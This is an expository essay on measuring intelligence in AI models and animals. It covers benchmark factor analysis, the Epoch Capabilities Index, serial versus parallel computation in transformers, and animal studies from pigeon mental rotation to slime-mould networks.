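Krakauer argues that the general factor is weakening. On four tests, covering general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and programming, the first component accounted for 92% of the variance in scores among eight models released from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among seven released from April to September 2024, and 64% among four released after that. He thinks this happened because companies at first all built bigger versions of similar models, then began to specialise, for example in long chains of reasoning or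 tool use.

These samples are far too small to establish a decline. One unusual model among four can change the result completely. Parallel analysis isn't possible with so few models, and in the samples where Krakauer could apply it, it never supported keeping a second factor. The first period is also about twice as long as the second, so it contains more of the general progress that makes scores rise together. As models approach full marks on a test, their scores on it differ less, which can weaken correlations even if the models haven't become more specialised. In Zhu's table from July 2026, which covers a longer list of tests, the first component still explains 79% of the variance. The lists are too different to settle whether there has been some decline, but the general factor clearly hasn't disappeared.

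### The Epoch Capabilities Index and its units

The research organisation Epoch AI uses this general pattern to give models a single public score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combined 39 benchmarks when Epoch AI described the Claudiness component. The index rests on a formula for the score of model *m* on benchmark *b*:

score(*m*, *b*) = σ(α*b* × (*Cm* − *Db*))

Here *Cm* is the model's capability, *Db* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α*b* is the slope, or how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. If α*b* is 1, a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%, a model 2 units above it scores 88%, and a model 1 unit below it scores 27%. Epoch AI chooses the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best fit all the known scores, so models don't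 all need to have taken the same tests.

Gregory Lewis argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that such an index can rank models but can't measure how far apart they are. Its zero and unit are arbitrary. GPT-5's score went from 2.7 to 150 when Epoch AI changed the scale, which is as harmless as switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit. The problem is that nothing shows that the step from 130 to 140 is the same amount of capability as the step from 140 to 150.

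The steps look equal only because of the assumed curve. Other curves can fit the data about as well and would space the models differently. Without assuming that every benchmark has a curve of the same shape, analysts can recover the order of the models but not the distances between them. Traditional IQ tests have a similar weakness, because they rank people and then spread the ranks along a bell curve by convention.

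As an example, Lewis compares two popular graphs of AI progress. The Epoch index rises in roughly a straight line, while the length of task that models can complete rises exponentially. He regards them as essentially the same graph with a transformed vertical axis. If task length measured capability in equal units, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be bigger than all the progress before it. A ranking is enough to establish that one model is better than another at something, but not whether AI progress is speeding up.

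### When people join the table

The curve in the Epoch formula always rises, so a test-taker with a higher capability should dominate one with a lower capability, meaning it should do better on every benchmark, apart from noise. The formula therefore can't represent systems like X and Y in the earlier example, each of which is better than the other at something.

This may be tolerable for a table of similar models, but not for one that includes people. Most people score nearly full marks on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, and close to chance on GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. Many models have shown the opposite pattern. Whatever difficulty and slope each test is given, if the index places the average person above such a model, it wrongly predicts that the person will score higher on GPQA, and if it places the person below, it wrongly predicts that the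 model will score higher on ARC-AGI.

In September 2026 a group of researchers extended the index to handle such cases. They added groups of people as test-takers, from average humans to committees of experts, and gave each test-taker four abilities instead of one. Each benchmark has its own weights for the four abilities and a difficulty level that their weighted sum has to reach, so a test-taker can make up for weakness in one ability with strength in another. The formula also allows for guessing, so the expected score on a four-option exam can't fall below 25%. The researchers also tried a version in which a benchmark requires all its abilities at once, but the calculations didn't settle on an answer.

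The researchers named the four resulting axes after the benchmarks that depend on them most:

- Fluid intelligence, with ARC-AGI, its successor ARC-AGI-2 and a test of visual puzzles.
- Scientific knowledge and reasoning, with GPQA, questions on chemistry and biology, and FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems.
- Agentic capabilities, with long tasks such as software projects and freelance work.
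- "Legacy QA", with older question-answering tests that models had mostly mastered by 2024.

The best models scored higher than every group of people on the science axis. On the hardest part of GPQA, the top model scored 95%, domain experts scored 81%, and skilled generalists scored 22%, slightly worse than guessing. But the science axis rewards broad recall, and even experts know only a small part of science, so this doesn't show that models are better scientists. On fluid intelligence, models had probably passed the average person but not the experts. On agentic tasks, they were about level with skilled generalists.

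The four-axis version also predicted left-out scores much better than a one-axis version. This is good evidence that one scale is not enough for people and models together, but weak evidence that the right number is four or that these are the right four. Only 6% of the cells in the table had scores, about six for each test-taker. With so little data, repeated runs of the calculation produced different sets of axes until the researchers added two assumptions. The first was that experts are at least as good as generalists on every axis, and committees at least as good as their members. The second was that a new model usually improves on its predecessor. Both seem reasonable as rough guides, but the first rules out the possibility that experts are worse than generalists at something, which is the sort of unevenness that a multidimensional analysis might be expected to find.

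Even with these assumptions, four of the ten runs placed the groups of people differently. In those runs, the best models were still below the average person on fluid intelligence and closer to passing every group on agentic tasks. The fourth axis, on which people lead, is particularly doubtful because nobody had given the leading models the tests that best define it. The researchers also projected when models would overtake each human group, and had them passing domain experts on fluid intelligence by spring 2027. These projections assume linear progress on a scale whose units depend on the chosen curve, so Lewis's objection applies to them too.

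The conflict between ARC-AGI and GPQA scores is also fading. ARC Prize, the organisation behind ARC-AGI, reported in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5% on the original version. The newest models therefore do well on both tests and may now outscore the average person on both. The analysis was also done too early to include GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release on 3 September. Describing older models alongside people still requires two axes, but a particular gap between humans and AI can close within a few years if developers work on it.

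### Dimensions that scores cannot reveal

An ability can appear as a factor only if the tests draw on it and the test-takers differ in it. Suppose every test-taker is equally good at recognising objects. That ability might add ten points to everyone's score on a test, but adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the correlations. Factor analysis would not detect the ability, however important it was. The same is true of an ability that every test-taker lacks.

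The AI models in these studies are fairly similar. Nearly all are transformers, the standard type of neural network for language, and as Krakauer notes, developers train them on overlapping collections of internet text. A strong general factor among them shows that their measured abilities tend to rise together, but it doesn't rule out a different kind of system having one ability without the others, as AlphaGo did.

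Even if the test-takers do differ, one test of a new ability is usually not enough to add a factor. If eleven of twelve tests measure the same ability and the twelfth measures something unrelated, the twelfth will form its own component with an eigenvalue of about 1. Parallel analysis on a table the size of Zhu's would discard that component because the cutoff is 1.57, and the analyst would report a single factor. If two of the twelve tests measured the new ability and correlated with each other at 0.8, their component would have an eigenvalue of about 1.8 and would pass. The number of factors therefore depends partly on how many tests of each kind people have written.

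Haznitrama and colleagues may have found an ability that standard benchmarks miss. They gave ten models versions of three tests that psychologists use on people. The models' combined scores correlated at 0.86 with their average on standard benchmarks, which is consistent with a general factor. But scores on one part, a picture version of Raven's matrices in which the test-taker completes a pattern of shapes, correlated with that average at only 0.09.

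The same picture test correlated at 0.87 with ARC-AGI-2, so it may measure a kind of visual reasoning that the other benchmarks barely measure. However, that correlation is based on only six models. With at most ten models, a correlation of 0.09 is also compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7. Some models also reported features that weren't in the pictures, so differences in their scores may partly reflect how well they see the shapes rather than how well they reason about them.

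## Sequential and parallel thought

The second line of the argument contrasts systems that work on many parts of a problem at once with people, who deliberate in steps. Computer scientists describe this difference with two quantities. A computation's work is its total number of basic operations. Its sequential depth is the length of the longest chain of operations in which each needs the result of the one before. Thought is more sequential when its depth is close to its work, and more parallel when its depth is much smaller.

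### Work and depth

Suppose someone wants to add 1,024 numbers. One adder that keeps a running total needs 1,023 steps. But 512 adders can each add one pair in the first round, which leaves 512 numbers. The second round leaves 256, the third 128, and after ten rounds only one is left. The total work is still 512 + 256 + … + 1 = 1,023 additions, but the depth, meaning the number of steps that must happen one after another, falls from 1,023 to 10.

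Even 5,000 adders would need ten rounds, because the last addition depends on a chain of nine earlier ones. With only 64 adders, the job would take 21 steps: eight for the first round, four for the second, two for the third and one for each of the other seven. Depth therefore sets the minimum time, and work determines how much hardware is needed to get close to that time.

Pairing works because the grouping of the numbers doesn't affect their sum. Repeated squaring can't be regrouped this way because each step uses the result of the previous one. You square a number, divide by a fixed number called the modulus and keep the remainder, then square the remainder and so on. If the first number is 3 and the modulus is 77, the results are 9, 4, 16 and 25. When the modulus has hundreds of digits and its prime factors are secret, nobody knows how to avoid doing the squarings one after another, though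 extra processors can speed up each one a little. Cryptographers use this to make puzzles that take a minimum time to solve. Someone who knows the factors can take a shortcut, however, so the depth of a problem can depend on what the solver knows.

A problem can seem sequential just because people usually solve it one step at a time. For example, a person tracking five cups through a list of 1,024 swaps would follow the swaps in order. But two consecutive swaps can be combined into one rearrangement of the cups, and so can two consecutive rearrangements. So 512 helpers could combine the list in pairs and finish in ten rounds, just as with addition.

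Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025), in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, call problems "wide" if many parts can be done at once and "deep" if they need a long chain of steps. A solver can fill in many blanks of an easy Sudoku independently, but in a hard one each blank depends on others. Enough processors could still try every filling at once, but the number of fillings grows exponentially with the size of the grid. Liu and colleagues therefore count a problem as inherently serial only if no circuit of manageable size can solve it in few steps.

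### What a single forward pass can compute

In a transformer, each layer works on all the input tokens at once. A forward pass therefore does many computations in parallel, but the number of layers stays the same however long the input is.

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) calculates upper limits on this depth for Google's Gemma 3 models, counting basic operations, such as adding two numbers, rather than layers. The longest chain behind a single token has at most 4,490 operations in the smallest model and 11,662 in the largest, which has 27 billion parameters. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 operations to the larger figure. By the usual rule of thumb of two operations per parameter, the largest model does about 54 billion operations for each token, an average of more than 4 million for each step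 of the chain.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that one forward pass of a network of this shape can solve only problems in a class called TC0. A problem belongs to TC0 if circuits with a fixed number of layers of simple gates can solve it for inputs of any length, with the number of gates growing no faster than some fixed power of that length. Each gate either does basic logic (and, or, not) or reports whether at least a certain number of its inputs are on.

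A single counting gate can decide a majority vote among a million voters. TC0 circuits can average a long list of numbers in a fixed number of layers, because their gates take any number of inputs, while the adders above took two. The proof replaces each part of the transformer with a small circuit of fixed depth and connects these circuits in the order of the transformer's layers. The transformer has a fixed number of layers, so the total depth is also fixed.

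Many problems that ordinary computers solve easily are probably outside TC0. One is deciding whether a system of linear equations has a solution in which no unknown is negative. Another is working out what follows from a set of if-then rules. *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) gives a small example in which A is true, A implies B, and A and B together imply C. A reasoner must derive B before it can derive C. Longer chains take more rounds of applying the rules, so a network that applies one round per layer will run out of layers if the chain is long enough.

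These problems are called P-complete. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. The P-complete problems are the hardest in P to speed up with parallel processors, in the sense that a fast parallel method for one would give a fast parallel method for everything in P. Most computer scientists believe there is no such method, but nobody has proved it. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026), a survey of the field, notes that it is still unknown whether TC0 and P are the same class.

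The result has other limits. It assumes that the numbers inside the network have limited precision, which is realistic. It concerns exact solutions for inputs of every length, so a transformer may still solve every instance it is ever given. It also doesn't cover a model that reads its own output. Merrill and Sabharwal suggest, more speculatively, that any design as parallel as the transformer will have similar limits. If so, developers face a trade-off, because parallelism also makes it practical to train such large models.

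### What a chain of thought adds

When a model writes a token and reads it back, the result of the last layer returns to the first, so each token makes a longer chain of operations possible. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows that the gain depends on how the number of written tokens grows with the length of the input.

If the number of tokens grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, so that doubling the input adds a fixed number of tokens, the model gains little or nothing. If it grows in proportion to the length, the model can imitate any machine that reads its input one symbol at a time and stores only which of a fixed number of states it is in. Such a machine can track the five cups, which have 120 possible orders. If the number of tokens can grow as any fixed power of the length, transformers can solve exactly the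 problems in P. This last result is about what is possible in principle. For an input of 1,000 tokens, even the square of the length is a million forward passes, which Merrill and Sabharwal expect would often be impractical.

A model can also get more depth without writing. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) shows that a transformer can follow the cups in one pass if its number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input's length. The pairing method explains why this is enough. Some experimental models instead repeat internal steps without putting them into words. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) compares this approach with written reasoning.

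Experiments broadly fit the theory. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (Kurtulush, 2026) tested three open models, once with room only for a short answer and once with a chain of thought. On two mathematics benchmarks, the chain of thought raised scores by 54 to 68 percentage points. The smallest model went from 23% to 91% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. On two multiple-choice benchmarks that mostly test knowledge, the chain of thought raised scores by 0 to 4.6 points.

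But the theorems can't explain these gains directly. GSM8K problems take two to eight steps, and a forward pass has room for a much longer chain of operations. Kurtulush acknowledges that the formal limit behind the study would apply only to prompts longer than is physically possible. The models probably failed because training hadn't taught them to do several steps of arithmetic inside one pass. The study also sorted benchmarks only roughly into deep and shallow. When another model labelled the individual questions by type of problem, its labels agreed poorly with the study's.

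Liu and colleagues offer a better comparison, because it holds the total number of tokens fixed. They cite results from Aggarwal and Welleck in which a model either wrote one long chain of thought or wrote several short ones and took a majority vote. The long chain did better on average across four mathematics benchmarks. This is good evidence that depth matters separately from the total amount of work. But voting is a crude form of parallel thought, since none of the short chains can use the others' results, and a better way of dividing the problem might narrow the gap.

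### Whether people think in sequence and machines in parallel

The common contrast between sequential human minds and parallel machines leaves out a great deal about both. *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation* (Reddy, 2025) uses this contrast to argue that human intelligence tests can't be applied to language models. It describes human thought as serial, with a small working memory, and a transformer as attending to its whole input at once.

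A person can recognise a face in about half a second. A neuron takes a few milliseconds to respond to another, so the brain has time for perhaps a hundred steps in a row. It can recognise a face in so few steps only because a vast number of neurons work at the same time. Memory must also work in parallel. An adult knows tens of thousands of words, and checking them one by one at five milliseconds each would take minutes, yet people recognise a familiar word almost immediately.

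Deliberate behaviour has a much lower information rate. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate that people process about 10 bits per second. One bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely options, and 10 bits are enough to choose among 1,024. A fast typist, for example, types about ten characters a second, and each letter carries only about one bit because English is so predictable. Meister also explained in an interview with The Transmitter that a typist could produce around 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second, which is again about 10 bits.

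Zheng and Meister got similar rates for speaking, reading, memorising digits and solving a Rubik's cube. They estimated that the senses take in about a billion bits per second, and *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* describes how they reached that figure. The eye has about 6 million cones, the cells that detect colour, and each sends about 270 bits per second, for a total of about 1.6 billion. Behaviour therefore uses about one bit in every hundred million that the senses take in.

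The estimate depends on what counts as information. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) points out that only differences that change the outcome of the task count. A typist adds information by pressing a different key, but not by pressing the same key slightly harder. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but thought that including unconscious processes such as walking could give much higher rates, according to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025).

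Other estimates for conscious tasks differ too, so the figure of 10 bits per second is best read as an order of magnitude. *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task* (Wu, Dufford and colleagues, 2016) gives 3 to 4 bits per second for the mental control that selects what reaches conscious attention. *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, an article by Angle for a brain-implant company, puts the bottleneck at less than 50 bits per second.

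More importantly, the estimate measures a person's choices, not the processing behind them. Someone who takes a second to pick out one of 1,000 acquaintances has produced about 10 bits, however many neurons were involved. A language model's output is also narrow by this measure. Gemma 3 chooses each token from a vocabulary of about 262,000, so a token can carry at most 18 bits, even though the largest Gemma 3 model does about 54 billion operations to produce it. The model must also finish each token before starting the next.

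People and language models both process a lot of information in parallel but produce their output in a narrow sequence. Machines can add parallel processing more easily. A model takes in a whole document at once, while a person reads it a few words at a time, and a company can run a thousand copies of a model on different parts of a job. A person can't think a thousand thoughts at once, and Meister told Scientific American that almost nothing is known about why.

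### The objection from inherently sequential problems

The theory supports an objection to the argument about tests. If some problems require many dependent steps, any system that solves them has to go through those steps, whether it is a person, an octopus or a computer chip. A test of sequential reasoning would then measure something real about a system, so it would be wrong to dismiss it as a test of human habits.

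The standard example of an inherently serial problem is finding the output of a circuit of logic gates for a given input, since each gate can't be computed until the gates that feed it have been. Liu and colleagues argue that many practical problems are also serial, including predicting the motion of many colliding bodies and planning a long series of decisions. They want benchmarks to put these problems in a separate category, so that testers can tell gains in depth from gains in width.

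The objection is largely right, and anyone who claims that sequential tests are only a human prejudice has to answer it. But it applies to fewer tests than it may seem to. As Liu and colleagues acknowledge, a problem can be serial in general even though most cases that come up in practice can be solved in parallel, and an approximate answer may need far fewer steps than an exact one. A rough forecast of where the colliding bodies will end up is enough for many purposes.

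Many tasks that people do in steps aren't inherently sequential. People do long division in steps, for example, but TC0 circuits can divide numbers of any length in a fixed number of layers. A test item on long division may well measure a useful ability, but it doesn't follow that every capable system must work through the problem in order. Testers would have to show this separately for each kind of problem.

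The objection also supports including sequential problems but not requiring written working, because a system might go through all the necessary steps internally and give only the answer. Nor is the objection a reason to leave out wide problems, such as finding one face in a crowd.

### Imitating a parallel method

Supporters of the argument can't claim that parallel thought makes more problems solvable, only that it changes the time and resources a solution takes. A sequential system with enough time and memory can carry out any parallel computation one operation at a time, as long as each operation comes after the ones it depends on. The number of steps then equals the total number of operations, so adding 1,024 numbers takes 1,023 steps instead of ten. Parallel processing probably can't replace sequential steps in every case, since extra processors don't seem to help much with problems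 like repeated squaring.

In practice, a system can lack an ability because using it would take too long or cost too much. A person doing the 54 billion operations needed to produce a single token by hand, at one per second, would take about 1,700 years. Imitating a system this way also requires a list of its operations. People recognise faces without knowing how they do it, so they couldn't write instructions for a clerk to follow. A system that reasons only in explicit steps might therefore fail to recognise a face even with unlimited time, because nobody can tell it the steps.

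If testers score only the final answer and allow plenty of time, a sequential method can earn the same marks as a parallel one. A tight time limit favours parallel methods, which is fair if the real task has the same limit. A driver, for example, has to notice a child in the road within a second or so.

Limits on answer length can make language models look less capable than they are, because the limits remove the written steps that the models use to gain depth. One model scored 23% on GSM8K with short answers and 91% with more room, so the lower score alone would make it look incapable of grade-school mathematics. Requiring a system to show all its working can penalise one that solves a problem in parallel, since it may have no step-by-step account to give.

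The difference also affects tests that measure tasks by how long they take people. Suppose one job is to check 1,000 unrelated documents, at an hour each, and another is a chain of 1,000 one-hour steps, each depending on the one before. Both jobs would take one person 1,000 hours, so these tests would treat them as equally long. But a thousand copies of a model that works at human speed could finish the first job in an hour, while the second would still take them the full 1,000 hours.

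## Animals that solve problems without human-style steps

A longer chain of steps takes more time, so researchers can use response times to study how a person or an animal solves a problem. They gradually change one feature of the problem and measure whether the answers take longer. This is especially useful with animals, which can't describe their methods.

### Mental rotation in people and pigeons

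In *Mental Rotation of Three-Dimensional Objects*, Shepard and Metzler (1971) showed eight adults pairs of line drawings of objects, each made of ten cubes joined into an arm with three right-angled bends. In half the pairs, the objects had the same shape but differed in orientation by 0 to 180 degrees. In the other half, one object was a mirror image of the other, so rotation could not make them match. Each person judged 1,600 pairs, pulling one lever for "same" and another for "different".

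Only 3.2% of the answers were wrong. When the shapes matched, people took about one second if the objects were already aligned, and the time rose in a straight line to between four and six seconds at 180 degrees. On average, every extra 60 degrees added about a second. All eight people said they had imagined one object turning until it lined up with the other, and that they couldn't turn it faster than a certain speed. Turning an object in depth took no longer than turning it flat on the page, although turning it in depth changes the drawing much more.

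*Rotational Invariance in Visual Pattern Recognition by Pigeons and Humans* (Hollard and Delius, 1982) describes a similar experiment with flat shapes. A pigeon pecked at a shape on the middle of three keys. Two more shapes then appeared on the side keys, one identical to the first and the other its mirror image. Half the birds got food for choosing the identical shape and half for choosing the mirror image. Training took about 40 sessions, and one of the ten birds never reached the required 80% correct. The researchers then rotated the side shapes by up to 180 degrees. They also gave the task to 22 students, who pressed the keys with a pointer.

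The pigeons and the students were about equally accurate. The students took longer the further the shapes were turned, but the pigeons' times stayed essentially flat. When the birds first saw rotated versions of two new shapes, they chose correctly 52 times out of 72, so they hadn't simply memorised the answers to particular pictures.

Hollard and Delius concluded that the pigeons presumably matched the shapes by parallel processing. Larger rotations would take longer for a bird that gradually turned a mental image, but not for one that compared the shape with many orientations at once or relied on a feature that rotation doesn't change, such as whether a hook on the shape curls clockwise or anticlockwise.

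### What a response time can show

A response time that stays the same at every angle rules out a chain of steps that gets longer with the angle, but it doesn't rule out all step-by-step processing. A bird that checked five features one after another, at a tenth of a second each, would take half a second at every angle.

Response times that rise in a straight line with the angle of rotation don't prove that processing is serial either. *A Parallel-Process Model of Mental Rotation* (Funt, 1983) describes a computer program that does Shepard and Metzler's task with hundreds of simulated processors spread over a sphere. Each processor stores a small part of the object's surface and messages only its neighbours. To turn the object, all the processors pass their parts along by a small angle at the same time, and they repeat this until the object is in position. If each round turned the object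 by 5 degrees, a turn of 60 degrees would take 12 rounds and one of 120 degrees would take 24. The program's times therefore rise in a straight line, as people's do, even though many processors work at once.

Response times are thus better evidence of how many steps happen in sequence than of how much processing happens in parallel. In *Serial vs. Parallel Processing*, the psychologist James Townsend argues that researchers can distinguish the two kinds of processing, but that many studies claiming to have done so used designs too weak to tell them apart. Even the human result has rival explanations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some critics think that people compare the objects part by part instead of turning a whole image, and two researchers who tracked eye movements also proposed a different explanation for the rising times.

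A flat line can also appear when animals do badly at every angle. Lonardo, Versace and Huber (2022), in *Recognition of rotated objects and cognitive offloading in dogs*, trained eight dogs to choose between two shapes. The dogs were right about 88% of the time when the shapes were upright but only 55% of the time when they were rotated, where guessing would give 50%. Most of the dogs did badly at every angle, so the size of the rotation made no difference. This doesn't explain the 1982 result, because those pigeons were clearly better than chance, but it matters for one of the later experiments by Delius and Hollard (1995), in which the birds' response times stayed flat while they chose wrongly 41% of the time.

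Pigeons may answer hastily and accept more errors, but that alone probably doesn't explain the difference between pigeons and people. Delius and Hollard report that when other researchers told people to answer as fast as possible, people's response times still rose with the angle, though less steeply, and their errors also rose sharply.

People's times are also flat when the wrong answer is a clearly different shape rather than a mirror image. People therefore seem to have a fast method too, but one that fails with mirror images. Delius and Hollard suspect that pigeons find mirror images easier to tell apart than people do. Their evidence is limited because their birds had practised on mirror images for a long time.

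Hollard and Delius also offered an evolutionary explanation. Pigeons look down at the ground, where objects have no fixed upright position, while people mostly see objects that gravity keeps upright. But results from other animals don't fit a simple explanation based on way of life. Hassett, Lord and Hampton (2022), in *Rhesus monkeys manipulate mental images*, found that six extensively trained monkeys took longer with larger rotations, as people do. The monkeys also made more errors with these rotations, so some of the extra time may reflect uncertainty and guessing. In an earlier study, baboons showed a human-like pattern when they saw the shapes on their right side, but the same research group couldn't repeat the finding. Hassett and colleagues think differences in training and method probably account for some of the disagreement. Some studies didn't use mirror images or didn't report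 response times.

Pigeons also do not always recognise objects equally well from every angle. *Picture-object recognition in a comparative approach* (Frohnwieser, 2013) reviews studies in which pigeons recognised new views of an object more easily when these lay between views they had already seen. Frohnwieser considers it still unclear whether recognition depends on viewpoint in either species. The flat line is good evidence that pigeons didn't use slow mental rotation on this task, but weaker evidence about what they did instead.

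### Categories with one rule or two features

Pigeons also differ from people in how they learn categories. Smith, Ashby and colleagues (2011), in *Pigeons' Categorization May Be Exclusively Nonanalytic*, used striped patches that varied in stripe width and tilt. In a one-rule task, only one feature determines the category, so wide-striped patches might belong to category A and narrow-striped ones to category B, whatever their tilt. A combined task uses both features. For example, if width and tilt each run from 0 to 100, a patch might belong to A whenever its tilt number is higher than its width number.

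On a chart that plots width against tilt, the combined task is the one-rule task rotated by 45 degrees, so the categories are equally far apart and equally spread out in both. People still learn the one-rule task faster, while the pigeons learned both equally fast.

The usual explanation is that people try out simple rules. This works quickly when a simple rule is correct, but can hold them back when it isn't. In the combined example, someone who put every patch with a width below 50 in category A would be right 75% of the time if the patches were spread evenly over the chart. That makes the rule tempting, but no width cutoff would make it fully correct. Pigeons seem instead to learn gradually which response goes with which patches, so it doesn't matter to them whether a simple rule would work. They learn both tasks equally fast, which also suggests that the combined task isn't harder in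 itself.

Pigeons generally need far more trials than people on both tasks, but they handle two features as easily as one. This makes them look clever on the combined task and slow on the one-rule task, where people find a shortcut that pigeons don't. A test of transfer might favour people again. Someone who has learned "wide stripes go in A" can apply the rule to stripes wider than any in training, while a bird that has only linked particular patches to responses may not know what to do with them.

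In *The Pigeon as a Machine*, Turner and Wasserman (2023) gave pigeons these two kinds of task and others with more complicated categories. The birds improved from about 55% to 95% correct on one of the easier tasks, and from about 55% to 68% on a harder one. A simple computer model, which linked features to rewarded responses and corrected itself after errors, learned in much the same way. This shows that a simple learning process can handle categories that people find hard to put into words, without anything like hidden reasoning.

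A later comparison by Smith and colleagues found that macaques and capuchin monkeys also learn the one-rule task faster, so the preference for simple rules doesn't depend on language. The choice of pictures can also affect the result. *Perception of Angle in Visual Categorization by Pigeons (Columba livia)* (Herbranson, Karas and Hardin, 2017) reports that pigeons failed to learn categories that depended on the angle of a line but learned equivalent categories made of moving dots. A test with only the lines might have suggested that pigeons couldn't learn that kind of category at all.

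### Ayumu's memory for numerals

The best-known claim that an animal beats people at a mental task concerns Ayumu, a young chimpanzee in Japan. *Working Memory of Numerals in Chimpanzees* (Inoue and Matsuzawa, 2007) reports tests of chimpanzees that had learned to touch numerals on a screen in ascending order. In the hardest test, five numerals appeared in random places for a fraction of a second before white squares covered them. The chimpanzee then had to touch the squares in the order of the hidden numerals. There are 120 possible orders, so guessing would rarely work.

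Ayumu was right about 80% of the time, whether the numerals stayed visible for 650, 430 or 210 milliseconds. University students did about as well as he did at 650 milliseconds, but fell to about 40% at 210. The eyes don't have time to move from one numeral to the next in 210 milliseconds, so Ayumu must have taken in most of the display at a glance. Inoue and Matsuzawa compared his ability to eidetic imagery, a rare and detailed visual memory found in some children.

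However, Ayumu had practised extensively and the students hadn't. Silberberg and Kearns (2009) trained two people on the task, and with practice they matched Ayumu's accuracy. *Do Young Chimpanzees Have Extraordinary Working Memory?* (Cook and Wilson, 2010) reported that two students, after practice, did substantially better than he did. Two people are too few to show what the average person could achieve, but enough to refute the claim that the task is beyond human memory. Ayumu was also the best of the chimpanzees tested, so neither he nor the trained people are typical of their species.

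The original experiment compared a practised chimpanzee with unpractised people, and the difference in practice could account for the whole gap. But it isn't obvious what equal training would be. People have read numerals since childhood and can follow spoken instructions, while a chimpanzee has to learn the symbols and the task through rewards. Giving both the same number of trials would ignore this. A better method is to train everyone until they stop improving, then report the final scores and how long the training took.

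Ayumu's performance is still impressive, but practised students matched his scores, so anyone who thinks that chimpanzees have a special kind of memory needs other evidence, such as a different pattern of errors. The students could have reached the same accuracy by a different method, such as grouping the numerals or silently naming them.

### Octopus arms and central control

An octopus has roughly 500 million neurons, most of them in its arms, which makes it a favourite example of a mind without a single centre. Sumbre and colleagues (2001), in *Control of Octopus Arm Extension by a Peripheral Motor Program*, cut the nerve connections between an arm and the brain, then stimulated the arm. It still extended much as it does in an intact animal, with a bend travelling towards the tip. The arm's own nerves can therefore organise this movement without the brain directing each muscle.

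The researchers started the movement themselves, so the experiment doesn't support the claim, sometimes made in popular accounts, that each arm has a mind of its own. An arm that can carry out a reach may still depend on the brain to decide when and where to reach.

Researchers long doubted that an octopus's brain could guide a single arm precisely, because octopuses had done badly at tasks that required it. In *Octopus vulgaris Uses Visual Information to Determine the Location of Its Arm*, Gutnick and colleagues (2011) report that octopuses learned to steer one arm through a three-compartment maze to the compartment with a visual marker. Since information from the eyes goes to the brain, the brain must have had some influence over where the arm went.

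Octopuses combine local and central control, in proportions that are uncertain and probably vary from task to task. Popular accounts overstate the difference from people, since human spinal reflexes also adjust muscles without waiting for the brain. But an octopus leaves much more of the detail to its arms. A test designed only to detect a central plan could miss what the arms contribute. Studying the severed arm couldn't have shown how the brain helps guide them.

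### A slime mould and a rail network

The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* has no neurons. It is a single giant cell that spreads in search of food and carries nutrients through a network of tubes. In *Rules for Biologically Inspired Adaptive Network Design* (2010), Tero and colleagues placed one at Tokyo's position on a small map and put food at the positions of 36 surrounding cities. They also shone light, which the organism avoids, on areas that represented mountains and water. Within about a day, the slime mould had covered the map and then shrunk to a network of tubes linking the food.

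The slime-mould networks resembled the region's actual railways. Tero and colleagues found that the rail network and the typical slime-mould network were both about 1.8 times as long as the shortest network that could join all the cities, and that the average distance between cities was similar in both. The railway was more resistant to damage. About 4% of single breaks would have cut off part of it, compared with about 14% for the slime mould in the version with light.

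The organism doesn't need a plan for this, because all its tubes adjust at the same time, each responding only to the flow through it. Tubes that carry more fluid grow thicker and those that carry less grow thinner. Suppose two equally thick tubes join the same two pieces of food, one twice as long as the other. The longer tube resists the flow more, so it carries only a third of the fluid. In a simplified version of the researchers' model, each tube's capacity then adjusts to match its share of the flow. The longer tube's share falls to a fifth in the next round and a ninth in the one after, until almost all the fluid goes through the shorter tube. With many food sources and changing flows, some extra connections survive, which makes the network more robust.

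A physical explanation for how the slime mould solves a problem doesn't rule out intelligence, because neurons follow physical laws too. A soap film stretched between pins also pulls itself into a short network, but it isn't considered intelligent. It is more useful to compare how many different problems each process can solve, and whether it uses information to pursue something like a goal. The slime mould does better than the soap film on these criteria because it finds food, avoids light and rebuilds its network when conditions change.

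This probably counts as a small amount of intelligence by Chilson and Schwitzgebel's broad definition, but it is very narrow. The researchers chose the map, used food to represent cities and decided which network properties to measure. The slime mould solved a transport problem only because they had presented it as a feeding problem, and the experiment gives no evidence that it could have solved a problem that can't be presented this way.

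### How the task and the measure affected the results

In these experiments, the abilities researchers could see depended largely on the task and measure they chose. If Hollard and Delius had recorded only accuracy, their pigeons and students would have looked much alike, because the difference appeared only in response times to mirror images. Smith and colleagues needed both of their category tasks to notice that pigeons don't share people's preference for simple rules, and a test of transfer might have shown a further difference. Researchers saw that octopuses can guide an arm by sight only after building a more suitable maze. Ayumu's apparent advantage, by contrast, disappeared when people practised. A poorly chosen test can therefore miss an unfamiliar ability, or suggest one that isn't there if the comparison is poorly matched.

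## Parallel and non-human methods inside AI systems

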